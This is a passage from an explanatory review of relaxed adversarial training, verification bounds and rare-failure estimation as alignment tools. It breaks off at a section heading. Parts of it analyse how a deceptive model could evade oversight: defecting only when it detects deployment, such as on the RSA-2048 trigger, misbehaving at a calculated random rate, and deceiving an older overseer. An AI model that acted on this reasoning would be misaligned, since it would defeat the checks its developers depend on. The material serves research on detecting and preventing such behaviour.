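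After 1,000,000 clean training steps, the risk is about 1% over 10,000 deployment steps, about 50% over a million, and 99.9% over a billion. The starting assumption is deliberately pessimistic, since it gives very unreliable models as much weight as reliable ones. Even so, this kind of testing gives strong assurance only if a model does far less in deployment than it did in training, and that condition is hard to meet.

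Continuing to train the model after its release doesn't solve this. As Hubinger points out, the real difference between n and m is whether people can recover from a failure, and a released model may take actions that nobody can undo. Making a single failure survivable helps much more. If a disaster requires at least two failures, the 1% risk in the example falls to about 0.01%. If the two failures must also be consecutive, it falls to a few in 100 million. These reductions assume that failures are independent, but a model that misbehaves deliberately may well do so repeatedly.

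### Failures that wait for a condition

The RSA-2048 model would pass any number of such tests, because its failures aren't random. The calculation requires training and deployment inputs to be indistinguishable, which Hubinger expects to be hard to guarantee, especially if the model is looking for differences. A deceptive model, which appears to share its developers' aims during training, could look for any sign that training is over and misbehave only when it finds one, a behaviour Hubinger calls conditional defection.

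If such a model can't find a sign, it might still misbehave at random, on the chance that it is in deployment. Hubinger calculates the best rate of misbehaviour for the model. Suppose it gains 1 unit if it behaves acceptably throughout training and then misbehaves at least once in deployment. If it behaves acceptably with probability p at each step, its expected gain is pⁿ(1 − pᵐ). This is highest when pᵐ = n/(m + n), so the chance of misbehaviour in deployment is m/(m + n), which is again about 1% for the numbers above.

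Under these assumptions, a deceptive model that can't recognise deployment is about as dangerous as one that fails by accident. It could be worse in practice, because it might misbehave only on the inputs where that would do the most damage. But most of the danger comes from models that can recognise deployment, and for those the adversary needs to describe conditions it can't create.

The overseer then has to estimate how the model would behave under such a condition without seeing an example. Hubinger argues that this may be manageable. A condition the model can't detect won't change its behaviour, so the overseer only has to consider conditions the model can detect. And since Amp(M) can consult M, it should know about every condition that M can detect.

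The last step of this argument is the weakest. An overseer who can consult a model can't necessarily read everything it has learned. A deceptive model may give a false answer when asked about its triggers, so the overseer needs a way to find them that doesn't rely on the model's honesty.

Christiano gives another reason to think the triggers can be found. Training makes part of a network capable only if that part does something on the training data. A malign failure requires capable behaviour, so it must use parts that were active during training, even if the trigger never appeared. The overseer could therefore study the model on ordinary data and look for signs that it is testing for some condition. Christiano warns that this reasoning is subtle and easy to get wrong. A model could also scramble this check, and telling whether two circuits compute the same function takes a lot of computation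 in general.

Some cases are harder still, because the model has no trigger yet. Hubinger considers a model that isn't deceptive now but would become so with more information or more time to think. The overseer would have to rule this out for every situation the model might meet, including those that other AI systems set up on purpose. He also considers a model that has learned its own version of the overseer's standard, which it might use to behave well or to predict which misbehaviour the overseer wouldn't object to.

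### Using a model to oversee itself

Because Amp(M) consists partly of M, a fault in the model could also corrupt its overseer. Hubinger calls this the recursion problem. He expects people to play a large part in Amp(M), at least at first, to keep it better aligned and more capable than M alone. He also points out that the method only has to work on the models that training passes through, not every possible model, so it can succeed by catching problems before they become serious.

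Developers can oversee each new version of the model with an older version that people already trust. Suppose a new version would need at least 129 training steps before it could deceive an overseer built from the old one. After 128 steps, the old overseer checks the latest version. If that version behaves unacceptably, the overseer checks the one halfway back and keeps halving the range until it finds where the problem began, which takes about seven further checks. Developers then return to the step just before that point and retrain the model differently.

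The halving works only if unacceptable behaviour persists, since otherwise the search could skip past it. The method also needs a safe estimate of how many steps the old overseer can be trusted for, and Hubinger doesn't explain how to get one. The limit depends on when the new model could deceive the old overseer, which may be well after the model has become unacceptable. That leaves some room for error, but if developers overestimate the limit, the overseer may already be deceived and report no problem.

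Even a trustworthy overseer might be unable to correct a bad model, which is what Hubinger calls the oversight problem. If ε is the highest failure probability that developers will tolerate, he needs four things to be true:

1. If the overseer puts a model's failure probability below ε, it really is below ε.
2. If a model's failure probability is above ε, some pseudo-input would convince the overseer of this.
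3. The adversary can find that pseudo-input without too much difficulty.
4. Training can find a good model without too much difficulty, and the overseer can be confident that it is good.

The overseer can address much of this problem by being suspicious. Hubinger wants it to remain very uncertain about any model it can't see into. A bad model then passes only if it can make the overseer confident that it is safe, and the adversary only has to find a plausible way for the model to fail. If most of a model is opaque, any failure that the visible part doesn't rule out is plausible enough.

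The drawback is that safe models can be penalised too. Suppose the overseer assigns every opaque model a 1% chance of unacceptable behaviour, while developers accept at most one in a million. Every opaque model is then penalised, and training doesn't favour safe ones over unsafe ones. The fourth condition therefore requires a model that is safe, useful and transparent enough for the overseer to be nearly certain that it will behave acceptably. Hubinger considers this the most critical of the four conditions because uncertainty no longer helps to satisfy it.

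### Why the scheme depends on transparency

Hubinger concludes that the proposal should mostly work if some method can make a good model transparent enough for the overseer to verify it, without reducing its performance too much. If no method can do this, he thinks the proposal is unlikely to work. The overseer would need more information about M than M itself has, at least on questions that matter for safety.

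He distinguishes three ways to do this. Researchers can inspect the finished model, reward it during training for being easy to inspect, or design its architecture so that its parts have known functions. He expects to need some combination of the three. The tools would have to show what facts the model relies on, what most influences its decisions, what goal it is pursuing if it searches for plans, and what it would do in situations that nobody can construct.

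The last item is close to what the pseudo-input scheme was supposed to provide. With a tool that predicted how the RSA-2048 model would respond to the factors, developers could find that failure fairly easily. Pseudo-inputs would still help to direct the search and turn its results into a training penalty. But developers would still need to understand the model, and the proposal is more useful as a description of what transparency tools would have to do than as a replacement for them.

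Hubinger sketches two designs. In one, the model has separate parts for its knowledge of the world, its search procedure and its goal. The overseer checks directly that the goal is acceptable, and then only has to make sure that the other parts don't favour some goals over others. In the other, the model has no goal and only makes predictions, which a person uses to decide what to do. Hubinger worries that such a model might not be able to compete with other systems.

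Readers doubted both designs. One thought there were probably many ways to be intelligent that don't divide neatly into knowledge, search and goals. Another questioned whether a very accurate predictor could work without search. To predict Apple's share price on the day of a product launch, for example, it might have to work out whether the company's engineers had solved a technical problem, and so search for the solution itself.

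### Objections to the proposal

One reader argued that training against the checker could produce the deceptive model it was meant to prevent, because a model can also avoid the penalty if its faults remain but the checker can no longer detect them.

Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns, but replied that the checker only has to work until the model becomes deceptive. Before then, the model isn't trying to fool anyone, and the danger is that training will happen to exploit a flaw in the checker. He considered this ordinary overfitting and thought it could be solved. He hoped to use the checker to enforce a property that is easy to verify and rules out deception, such as myopia. A myopic model pursues only its immediate task, so it has no reason to behave well now for the sake of a later gain.

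This reply makes the timing of the checks crucial. The models in *Sleeper Agents* were already deceptive when their safety training began, and adversarial training then hid the behaviour without removing it. Christiano had earlier warned of a similar problem with transparency tools, where developers who keep training away the failures they can understand may be left with failures they can't. He advised developers who lacked confidence in their methods to treat a potential catastrophe as a near miss and seriously rework the project, instead of training the failure away and carrying on.

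**Proposing a dangerous situation may be harder than checking for one.** One reader objected that the adversary has to think of the situation in advance, while the model only has to react when it comes, and that the model might not contain any sign that it would react badly. According to the reader, Hubinger replied by pointing to his discussion of models that become unacceptable only when they learn more or think for longer.

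The reader suggested that in other cases the model must already have worked out the situation, and an adversary that could see inside the model might find the answer there. This fits the RSA-2048 example, where the model has to store the number or some way of recognising it. The suggestion doesn't help with a model that would react badly to something it has never represented. The objection is therefore strongest in the cases that Hubinger had already listed as hard, and his reply doesn't make them easier.

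**Training changes which situations the model will encounter.** The penalty depends on how likely each situation is in deployment. Training affects that likelihood because the released model may change the world, and people will use a model differently depending on how it behaves. A reader worried that this could lead to a cycle. The adversary proposes a situation, and training makes it less likely to arise, so the adversary stops proposing it. Without the penalty, the situation becomes more likely again, and the adversary goes back to proposing it.

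The same reader reported that Hubinger now preferred to avoid pseudo-inputs and check directly for a property such as myopia. The reader also suggested asking what would happen if training stopped and the model were deployed immediately. This seems the simplest fix, because the probabilities in each round then refer to one specific model. But it doesn't guarantee that training converges, and the overseer still has to predict a future that the model itself affects.

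**People may have to judge too much in advance.** A reader also observed that the scheme seems to require people to decide before deployment what is acceptable, even in future situations they can barely imagine. The reader tentatively suggested making responsiveness to feedback part of acceptability. The overseer would then have to verify that the model keeps accepting correction, which may be easier than judging every possible situation beforehand.

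### Whether anyone has built it

The only experiments in Hubinger's essay are numerical calculations of the risk when a deployment can survive one or more failures, and it reports no training runs. His repository *relaxed-adversarial-training* (evhub, 2019) contains the essay's source text and was last updated two days after it was created. Neither the essay nor the readers' discussion of it mentions an attempt to build the full scheme, and it is unclear whether anyone has tried.

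To try part of the proposal, a developer can simply ask a language model to describe situations in which another model might misbehave, and then write inputs that match. But if someone can write the input, this is an ordinary input-space attack. Pseudo-inputs offer something new only when nobody can write the input. The developer then needs a reliable way to judge what the model would do, which the proposal leaves to transparency tools. A later proposal by Adam Jermyn lets the adversary change the model's hidden activations directly instead of describing an input.

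## Relaxations that bound the worst case

An overseer given a pseudo-input has to judge what a model would do in a situation that nobody can produce. Verification replaces this judgement with a proof. If a verifier can show that no attack in a relaxed set makes the network fail, then no permitted input can make it fail either.

Christiano treats searching for failures and proving that none exist as two sides of one problem, which optimisation theory calls the primal and the dual. The adversary works on the primal, looking for an input on which the system behaves badly. The most direct solution to the dual is to list every input and show that the system behaves well on each. If each input consists of 100 yes-or-no values, the list would have about 10³⁰ entries. Allowing the adversary more attacks can make the proof much shorter, because the larger set of attacks may have a simpler shape.

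The kind of proof determines which extra attacks the adversary can use. If the proofs use linear inequalities, the adversary may attack an extended version of the network that includes internal states the real network never enters. If they use sums of squares, the adversary may offer a pseudodistribution, which is a table of averages that need not describe any real distribution over attacks. If they use first-order logic, the adversary may offer any mathematical structure that satisfies the axioms and contains an attack.

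### Bounding a small network

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad y=h_1+h_2$$

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. Suppose any y above 2.5 counts as a failure.

The network never fails, because y is at most 2. If both ReLUs receive positive numbers, x₂ cancels and y = 2x₁. If only one does, y is either x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, and if neither does, y is 0. Checking these cases gives an exact proof, but each additional ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with 50 ReLUs could have about 10¹⁵.

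Interval bound propagation (IBP) needs far less computation. It records only a lower and an upper bound on each number in the network. If the inputs to a layer lie within r of a centre c, and the layer computes Wx + b, its outputs lie within |W|r of Wc + b, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. In the example, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both lie between −2 and 2, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. The adversary reaches 4 by setting h₁ = h₂ = 2. No allowed input produces this state, since it would require x₁ = 2. IBP permits it because the intervals don't record that raising x₂ increases x₁ + x₂ but decreases x₁ − x₂.

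A linear relaxation keeps some of this information. If the input z to a ReLU lies between −2 and 2, its output h is at least 0, at least z and at most z/2 + 1. These three lines enclose a triangle, and the adversary may choose any point in it. Adding the upper limits for the two ReLUs gives

$$y\ \le\ \frac{x_1+x_2}{2}+1+\frac{x_1-x_2}{2}+1\ =\ x_1+2\ \le\ 3$$

Here x₂ cancels, as it does in the real network. The adversary can still reach 3 by choosing x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 and setting both hidden values to 1.5, although both would be 1 in the real network. The inequality above is a dual solution in Christiano's sense, because it covers every input in one line.

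Eric Wong and Zico Kolter used the dual of this linear program to bound deeper networks. A related method, CROWN, bounds each ReLU with one line above and one below, then substitutes these lines backwards through the layers until only the inputs remain. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor, α,β-CROWN, which adjusts the lines by gradient ascent to tighten the bound. Where the bound is still too loose, α,β-CROWN splits the problem into cases, a strategy known as branch and bound.

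### The semidefinite bound

*Certified Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) bounds how fast the output of a network with one hidden layer can change. If each input coordinate can move by at most ε, the output can rise by at most ε times the size of the largest gradient in the permitted region, where a gradient's size is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. FGSM, by contrast, uses only the gradient at the starting point.

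In the example, let a₁ and a₂ be the slopes of the two ReLUs, each between 0 and 1. The gradient is (a₁ + a₂, a₁ − a₂), and the absolute values of its entries add up to at most 2. Since y is 0 at the centre and ε is 1, y is at most 2, which is its true maximum. For a large network, though, finding the worst combination of slopes is a hard problem that resembles MAXCUT, the task of splitting a graph's nodes into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore relaxed the problem again, using a well-known semidefinite relaxation of MAXCUT.

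To see what this second relaxation permits, write each slope as (1 + s)/2 and the signs of the two gradient entries as t₁ and t₂. The quantity to maximise is

$$\tfrac12\bigl[\,2t_1+t_1(s_1+s_2)+t_2(s_1-s_2)\,\bigr]$$

If all four variables are 1 or −1, one of the inner brackets is always 0 and the other is 2 or −2, so the maximum is 2. The semidefinite adversary supplies only a table of average products, such as the average of t₁s₁, instead of choosing values for the variables. The table must never make the average of a square negative. The adversary can set the average of t₁ to 1, the averages of t₁s₁, t₁s₂ and t₂s₁ to 0.71, and that of t₂s₂ to −0.71, which gives 1 + √2, or about 2.41. No real distribution has these averages, so this is a simple example of a pseudodistribution.

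| Method | What the adversary may choose | Highest y | Does it prove that y stays below 2.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact analysis | Real inputs | 2 | Yes |
| Semidefinite relaxation | A consistent-looking table of average products | 2.41 | Yes |
| Linear (triangle) relaxation | Any point in each ReLU's triangle | 3 | No |
| Interval arithmetic | Any value in each hidden unit's range | 4 | No |

The triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU, so in the example, no method that relaxes each ReLU separately can prove a limit below 3. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman et al., 2019) showed that the same limitation applies to a whole family of verifiers, including CROWN. Even solving the triangle relaxation to its optimum often left a large gap to exact verification. A verifier can avoid this limitation by considering several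 ReLUs together or splitting the problem into cases.

### Training on the bound

Certified training uses a bound of this kind as the training loss. For a classifier, the bound gives the lowest possible score for the correct label and the highest possible scores for the others, or directly bounds the differences between them. Training computes the loss from these pessimistic scores, so the true worst-case loss lies between two quantities that can be computed:

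$$L(\text{attack found by PGD})\ \le\ \max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\ \le\ L(\text{pessimistic scores})$$

Adversarial training minimises the loss found by an attack, which is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, while certified training minimises an upper bound. Raghunathan and colleagues argue that minimising the upper bound is safer. A weak attack underestimates the worst-case loss, which can draw training towards networks that merely defeat that attack. When the upper bound is loose for a network, it overestimates that network's worst-case loss, so training tends to avoid such networks.

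Solving a semidefinite program at every training step would take too long, but the dual removes the need. For any vector c, the worst-case score difference f between a wrong label and the correct one satisfies

$$f(x+\delta)\ \le\ f(x)+\frac{\varepsilon}{4}\Bigl[D\,\lambda^{+}_{\max}\bigl(M-\mathrm{diag}(c)\bigr)+\sum_i\max(c_i,0)\Bigr]$$

Here M is a matrix built from the network's weights, D is its number of rows, and λ⁺max is the largest eigenvalue, or 0 if all the eigenvalues are negative. Since every c gives a valid bound, training can adjust c and the weights together to lower the bound. Training then doesn't have to solve the adversary's maximisation, and each step produces an up-to-date certificate.

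Raghunathan and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units on MNIST. It misclassified 4.2% of clean images, and they proved that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could raise its error above 35%. They compared this network with one of the same design trained on Wong and Kolter's linear-programming bound.

| Network | Error under PGD | Semidefinite bound on error | Linear-programming bound on error |
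|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the semidefinite bound | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| Trained on the linear-programming bound | 22% | 93% | 26% |

Each bound is informative only for the network trained with it, although both networks resist PGD reasonably well. An adversarially trained network of the same design had an error of 11% under PGD, but its semidefinite certificate was far weaker. A proof can therefore fail because the network and the verifier are mismatched. Wong and Kolter's approach also extended to deeper networks, and produced a four-layer network with a proven error of at most 5.7%.

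### Why loose bounds can train better networks

Networks trained on interval bounds, the loosest in common use, have often reached higher certified accuracy than networks trained on tighter bounds. Certified accuracy is the share of images for which a verifier can prove that the network gives the correct label throughout the permitted region. Researchers call this result the paradox of certified training, because a tighter bound describes the worst case more accurately and so would seem better to train on.

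This is partly because training changes the network to suit the bound. Suppose the example network computes ReLU(x₁ + wx₂) and ReLU(x₁ − wx₂), with a weight w between 0 and 1. The true maximum is 2 for every w, while the triangle bound is 2 + w and the interval bound is 2 + 2w. Training on the interval bound will push w towards 0, where all three equal 2. Training can therefore produce a network that is easy to verify, even though the convex barrier limits what a verifier can prove about a given network.

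With w at 0, the network ignores x₂, although using x₂ never made its worst case any worse. In a real classifier, x₂ might help to recognise ordinary images, so interval training can discard useful features merely because the bound overestimates their effect on the worst case.

Adaptation is only part of why tighter bounds do worse. Jovanović and colleagues found that tighter relaxations also make the training objective discontinuous and harder to optimise, as cited in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026). This can happen with CROWN, which uses either 0 or z as the line below a ReLU, whichever leaves the smaller triangle. If z ranges from −1 to 0.99, CROWN uses 0, and the proven minimum of h is 0. If the top of that range rises to 1.01, it uses z, and the proven minimum drops to −1. A tiny change in the weights can therefore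 make the loss jump, and the gradient doesn't show that a jump is near. Interval bounds, by contrast, change continuously with the weights.

The paradox has exceptions. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) retrained the main methods with the same code and careful tuning. One of these methods, CROWN-IBP, uses intervals for the hidden layers and a tighter linear bound for the output. Its certified accuracy was lower than plain IBP's on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255 (32.59% against 35.28%), but higher at 2/255 (57.11% against 55.99%) and on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet (22.14% against 19.82%).

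The most successful recent methods combine intervals with attacks. MTL-IBP uses a weighted average of the two losses:

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{interval}}$$

Another method, SABR, first runs PGD and then computes intervals only for a small box around the point it finds. Both methods put less pressure on the network to discard useful features, but their training loss can fall below the true worst case, so a low loss does not guarantee robustness. A slower verifier, such as α,β-CROWN, provides the guarantee by checking the network after training.

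### Certified accuracy in 2026

Melis and colleagues added a teacher to this combination. They trained the teacher network adversarially, then trained a second network of the same design to match the teacher's outputs while lowering its own interval loss. Their method, AD-CERT, produced the highest certified accuracy among the ReLU networks they compared. The table also shows the teachers, which they attacked with AutoAttack.

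| Images and limit | Teacher, clean images | Teacher, under attack | AD-CERT, clean images | AD-CERT, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43% | 93.83% | 98.85% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% | 33.16% | 40.06% | 28.19% |

On MNIST, getting a guarantee lowers accuracy very little. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, certified accuracy is only about six points below the teacher's accuracy under attack, but clean accuracy is almost 20 points lower. An ordinarily trained network of this design labels 91.27% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly.

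The teachers are very hard to certify. Melis and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images in any setting, given 1,000 seconds per image. Ten images is a small sample, but De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, checked 500 images for similar teachers and certified 17.4% on TinyImageNet and 1.2% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but none at 8/255. Some of the uncertified images may well be robust, because a verifier that times out hasn't found a failure.

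Networks with a different structure do better at the larger limit. SortNet, whose output can't change by more than its input does, reaches 40.39% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The top model on RobustBench scores 75.28% under attack at the same limit, but it has no guarantee and differs in other ways too. Certified accuracy is also lower on harder data. De Palma's method certified 14.12% of ImageNet images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, at a limit of only 1/255.

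Even these figures are probably too high. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) point out in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that researchers commonly use the test images to choose training settings. When Kaulen and colleagues used separate images instead, the results on CIFAR-10 were always worse. They also found that careful tuning made plain IBP competitive at 8/255, and concluded that progress at this larger limit had stalled. Mao and colleagues had already found that the advantage of newer methods shrank once the older ones were tuned as carefully.

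A proof also has to hold on a real computer, which rounds numbers. In earlier verification competitions, a counterexample could fall outside the permitted region by a small tolerance and still count. One tool could therefore prove a property while another submitted an accepted counterexample to it. For the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues required every counterexample to lie exactly within the region, but they acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on how a program does the arithmetic.

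### Charging the adversary for its changes

The methods above set the same limit on how much the adversary can change each image. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) lets the adversary shift the whole data distribution, with a penalty for larger shifts. The shift is measured by the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average transport cost of turning one distribution into another by moving its probability. An adversary that can move the distribution by a distance of up to ρ can change a few examples a lot or many examples a little. Its options include every attack that changes each example at a transport cost of at most ρ, so this is a relaxation of the per-example attack.

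Sinha and colleagues relaxed the problem once more by replacing the limit ρ with a price γ per unit of distance. The adversary can then treat each example z₀ separately:

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)=\max_z\bigl[\,\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\,\bigr]$$

Here ℓ is the loss and c(z, z₀) is the penalty for changing z₀ into z. Suppose the loss rises by 4 for every unit that z moves, and the penalty for moving a distance d is d²/2. The adversary then moves z by 4/γ, so doubling γ halves the change. In training, the developer draws an example, follows the gradient from it to the point where the loss minus γ times the penalty is highest, and updates the network on that point.

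By duality, the worst average loss within distance ρ equals the smallest value of γρ + E[φ_γ] over all penalties γ, where E is the average over the original data. Every γ therefore gives an upper bound on that loss, provided that the adversary finds the true maximum for each example.

PGD isn't guaranteed to find that maximum, but here a guarantee is possible if the loss is smooth and the penalty for changing the input is large enough. The subtracted penalty then curves downwards more steeply than the loss can curve upwards, so the objective has a single peak and gradient ascent reaches it. Networks with ReLUs don't qualify because their slopes change abruptly, so Sinha and colleagues recommend smooth alternatives. A large penalty corresponds to a small ρ, so the guarantee covers only small to moderate changes. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, which is about as long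 as other adversarial methods take.

It also concerns average loss, which can stay low despite a very rare failure, even after the adversary has shifted the distribution a little. The method is therefore more suitable for a developer who expects the data to change than for one who wants to rule out a single catastrophe.

### The obstacle of scale

Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and known methods can take time that grows exponentially with network size. Interval bounds are quick to compute, but their error grows exponentially with depth. Exact verification is slow even for small image classifiers. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying their selected MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255. Cutting the time limit per image from 1,000 to 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours without changing the comparison.

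*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets, with 3,618 problems in total. α,β-CROWN came first, ahead of Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code.

The largest network in the 2026 competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though the tools did not necessarily solve its problems. A language model with 7 billion parameters is about 50 times larger. The competition's sentence classifier had only about 4,000 parameters and 30 input numbers. One set of image problems used vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, but these had fewer than 80,000 parameters. Another set used image generators that combined transformers with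 other kinds of network. These had up to 68 million parameters, but their problems had only five input numbers. Research on tighter relaxations also uses small networks. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) describes test networks with up to about 1.05 million parameters.

Language models also take a much wider range of inputs. A proof about small changes to known prompts would not cover an unfamiliar prompt, and a region large enough to contain every possible prompt would make the bounds extremely loose.

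Christiano thinks verifying a complex model is very hard, but may be possible if developers train the model to be easy to verify and prove only a property that it satisfies by a wide margin. Certified training supports the idea of training for easy verification, since it turns networks that verifiers can barely handle into ones they can often certify. Raghunathan and colleagues compare it to writing programs so that they can be formally verified, even though no general method can verify every program.

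### The specification problem

A verifier also needs an exact statement of what to prove. For an image classifier, this can be that the label stays the same for any change to the image within a given limit. For a language model, a developer might want to prove that it never deceives its user, but no one has a formula that decides whether a piece of text is deceptive. Christiano thinks this seems at first to be the more serious obstacle, and he suggests three ways around it, though he doesn't think any of them is enough by itself.

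His first suggestion is to train a model of the overseer and use it as the specification. This model can be slow, because the finished system doesn't need to run it. Verification would then transfer the reliability of a slow model to a fast one, but someone would still have to make sure the slow model was reliable.

The second suggestion addresses that through amplification. If developers trust a model of the original person, they can build a trusted model of a more capable overseer, which is that person with AI assistance. They could repeat this at each stage, using verification to extend trust to the next. The first stage remains a problem, though developers might limit it to a narrow range of questions or to weaker models.

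The third suggestion needs no formal specification. Developers would extend a checker that detects catastrophes to cover the relaxed adversary's larger set of attacks. In the small network this is easy, because a checker can compare y with 2.5 even for the impossible state h₁ = h₂ = 2. A checker for deception would have to evaluate objects such as a pseudodistribution over conversations, which is at least as strange as evaluating a pseudo-input. Christiano notes that the result would have a subtle statistical meaning and no longer be a certificate in the traditional sense.

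In the comments on Christiano's post, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah objected that the specification problem looked fatal unless verification was combined with other methods. Using verification only to pass guarantees from one model to the next seemed possible to Shah in theory, but very resource-intensive. Shah argued that most verification techniques assume unlimited fast access to the specification, whereas an overseer's judgement is slow and developers would have to extend it to every possible input.

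Christiano replied that the specification doesn't need to be faster than the model. If it takes somewhat more compute to run, verification should take only somewhat more too. Shah then suggested that the main difficulty was how many times a verifier would have to query the model and the specification. He expected a worst-case guarantee to need orders of magnitude more queries than training, and the gap to widen in more complex environments.

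Christiano doubted that this was true in general. Verification might add little overhead if the property is easy to satisfy, so that every model has a close neighbour with the property, and the task is hard enough to need nearly all of the model's capacity. Shah agreed that his own argument didn't always hold and so wasn't a clear obstruction.

The results on images don't settle this disagreement. Certified robustness at 8/255 is evidently not an easy property in Christiano's sense, because networks lose a lot of accuracy to get it. Never behaving unacceptably might be easier, since a model can achieve that by refusing or doing nothing useful. But testing this would require specifying what counts as unacceptable, and nobody in the exchange answered Shah's point about extending an overseer's judgement to every input.

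## Estimating the probability of failures nobody has found

A certified bound has to hold for every input in a region, and verifiers are far from proving one for a large language model. An estimate of how often the model will fail is weaker than a proof but may be easier to get. It requires a model M, a distribution D of inputs and a detector C that returns 1 for an unacceptable output. The quantity to estimate is

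$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\bigl[C(M(x))=1\bigr]$$

The simplest way to estimate the probability of failure is to run the model on random inputs and count the failures. Suppose a model fails on 1 in 100 million inputs. A million random tests would have about a 1% chance of showing a failure, while a billion uses would produce about ten. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) points out that even a behaviour with a probability of one in a million may occur thousands of times a day in a widely used model.

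The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) proposes estimating such probabilities without finding a failing input. ARC treats a team of human attackers as a distribution over inputs. Even if the team never finds a failure, its way of searching has some small chance of success, and ARC wants to estimate that chance. ARC expects its estimators to supply the relaxation that relaxed adversarial training needs.

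### A benchmark with known answers

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared four estimators on an event simple enough for them to measure its true probability. The event was a language model choosing one particular next token when given random text. The model always chose its highest-scoring token, so all the randomness came from the input.

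The models were transformers with one, two or four layers. The eight input distributions included strings of hexadecimal characters, random English words, and "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by capital letters and punctuation. Wu and Hilton drew the token at each position independently. To measure the true probabilities, they ran the models on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They picked 256 target tokens per distribution with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. The rarest would have appeared only about four times, so their measured probabilities are rough.

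Each estimator could use about as much computation as 65,536 (2¹⁶) runs of the model. With that budget, random sampling has less than a 1% chance of producing a token whose probability is 1 in 10 million.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, in which failures are more common, and corrects for the change. Suppose a model fails only when its input starts with six hexadecimal f's. Each character has 16 possible values, so the probability of failure is 1/16⁶, or about 1 in 17 million. If the estimator draws an f half the time for each of the first six characters, 1 in 64 inputs will fail. Each failing input is 8⁶, or 262,144, times as common as in the original distribution, so the estimator gives it a weight of 1/262,144. The estimate averages 1/64 × 1/262,144, which equals the true probability of 1/16⁶.

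In general, if p(x) is the original probability of an input and q(x) is its probability under the new distribution, each failure counts as p(x)/q(x). This correction is right on average for any q that can produce every failing input, but a poor q makes the estimate very noisy. The two importance-sampling estimators choose q in different ways:

$$q_i(x_i)\propto p_i(x_i)\,e^{s_i(x_i)/T},\qquad q(x)\propto p(x)\,e^{M_t(x)/T}$$

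The formula on the left belongs to Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS). For each position i, ITGIS uses gradients to compute a score sᵢ for every token, which approximates how much that token raises the model's score for the target t. It then samples high-scoring tokens more often, with the parameter T controlling how strongly it favours them. ITGIS still samples each position's token separately, so it can't account for a target that appears only when, say, the last two tokens match.

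Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS), on the right, samples from a distribution based on the target's score Mₜ on the whole input. It can't draw from this distribution directly, so it takes a random walk through possible inputs. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a replacement token, much as GCG does, and accepts or rejects the change so that the walk visits inputs in proportion to their probability under the distribution.

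### Reading the tail of a fitted distribution

The other two estimators use activation extrapolation. They run the model on ordinary random inputs, fit a distribution to its internal values, and calculate how much of that distribution lies where the model would output the target.

Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) is a simple baseline. It measures how far the target token's logit, the score the model gives it before choosing a token, falls below the highest logit, and assumes that this gap is normally distributed. If the gap averages 10 points with a standard deviation of 2, it must shrink by 5 standard deviations for the target to have the highest logit. GLD then estimates the probability of this at about 3 in 10 million, even though it never happened in the sample.

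Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) works with the vector from which the model computes its logits. It splits each sampled vector into a part a, along a direction that favours the target, and a remainder b, chosen so that a and b are uncorrelated. QLD then assumes that they are also independent, which lets it combine the a from one input with the b from another. From n inputs it gets n² artificial vectors, so 65,536 inputs would give about 4.3 billion. The estimate is the share of these vectors for which the model would choose the target. QLD can compute this share without checking every pair because it sorts the values of a.

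However, uncorrelated values can still be dependent. Suppose the model outputs the target only when a and b are both in their top 1 in 10,000. QLD would estimate a probability of 1 in 100 million. But if the same inputs always produce both extremes, the true probability is 1 in 10,000, and if no input produces both, it is zero.

### Which estimators did better

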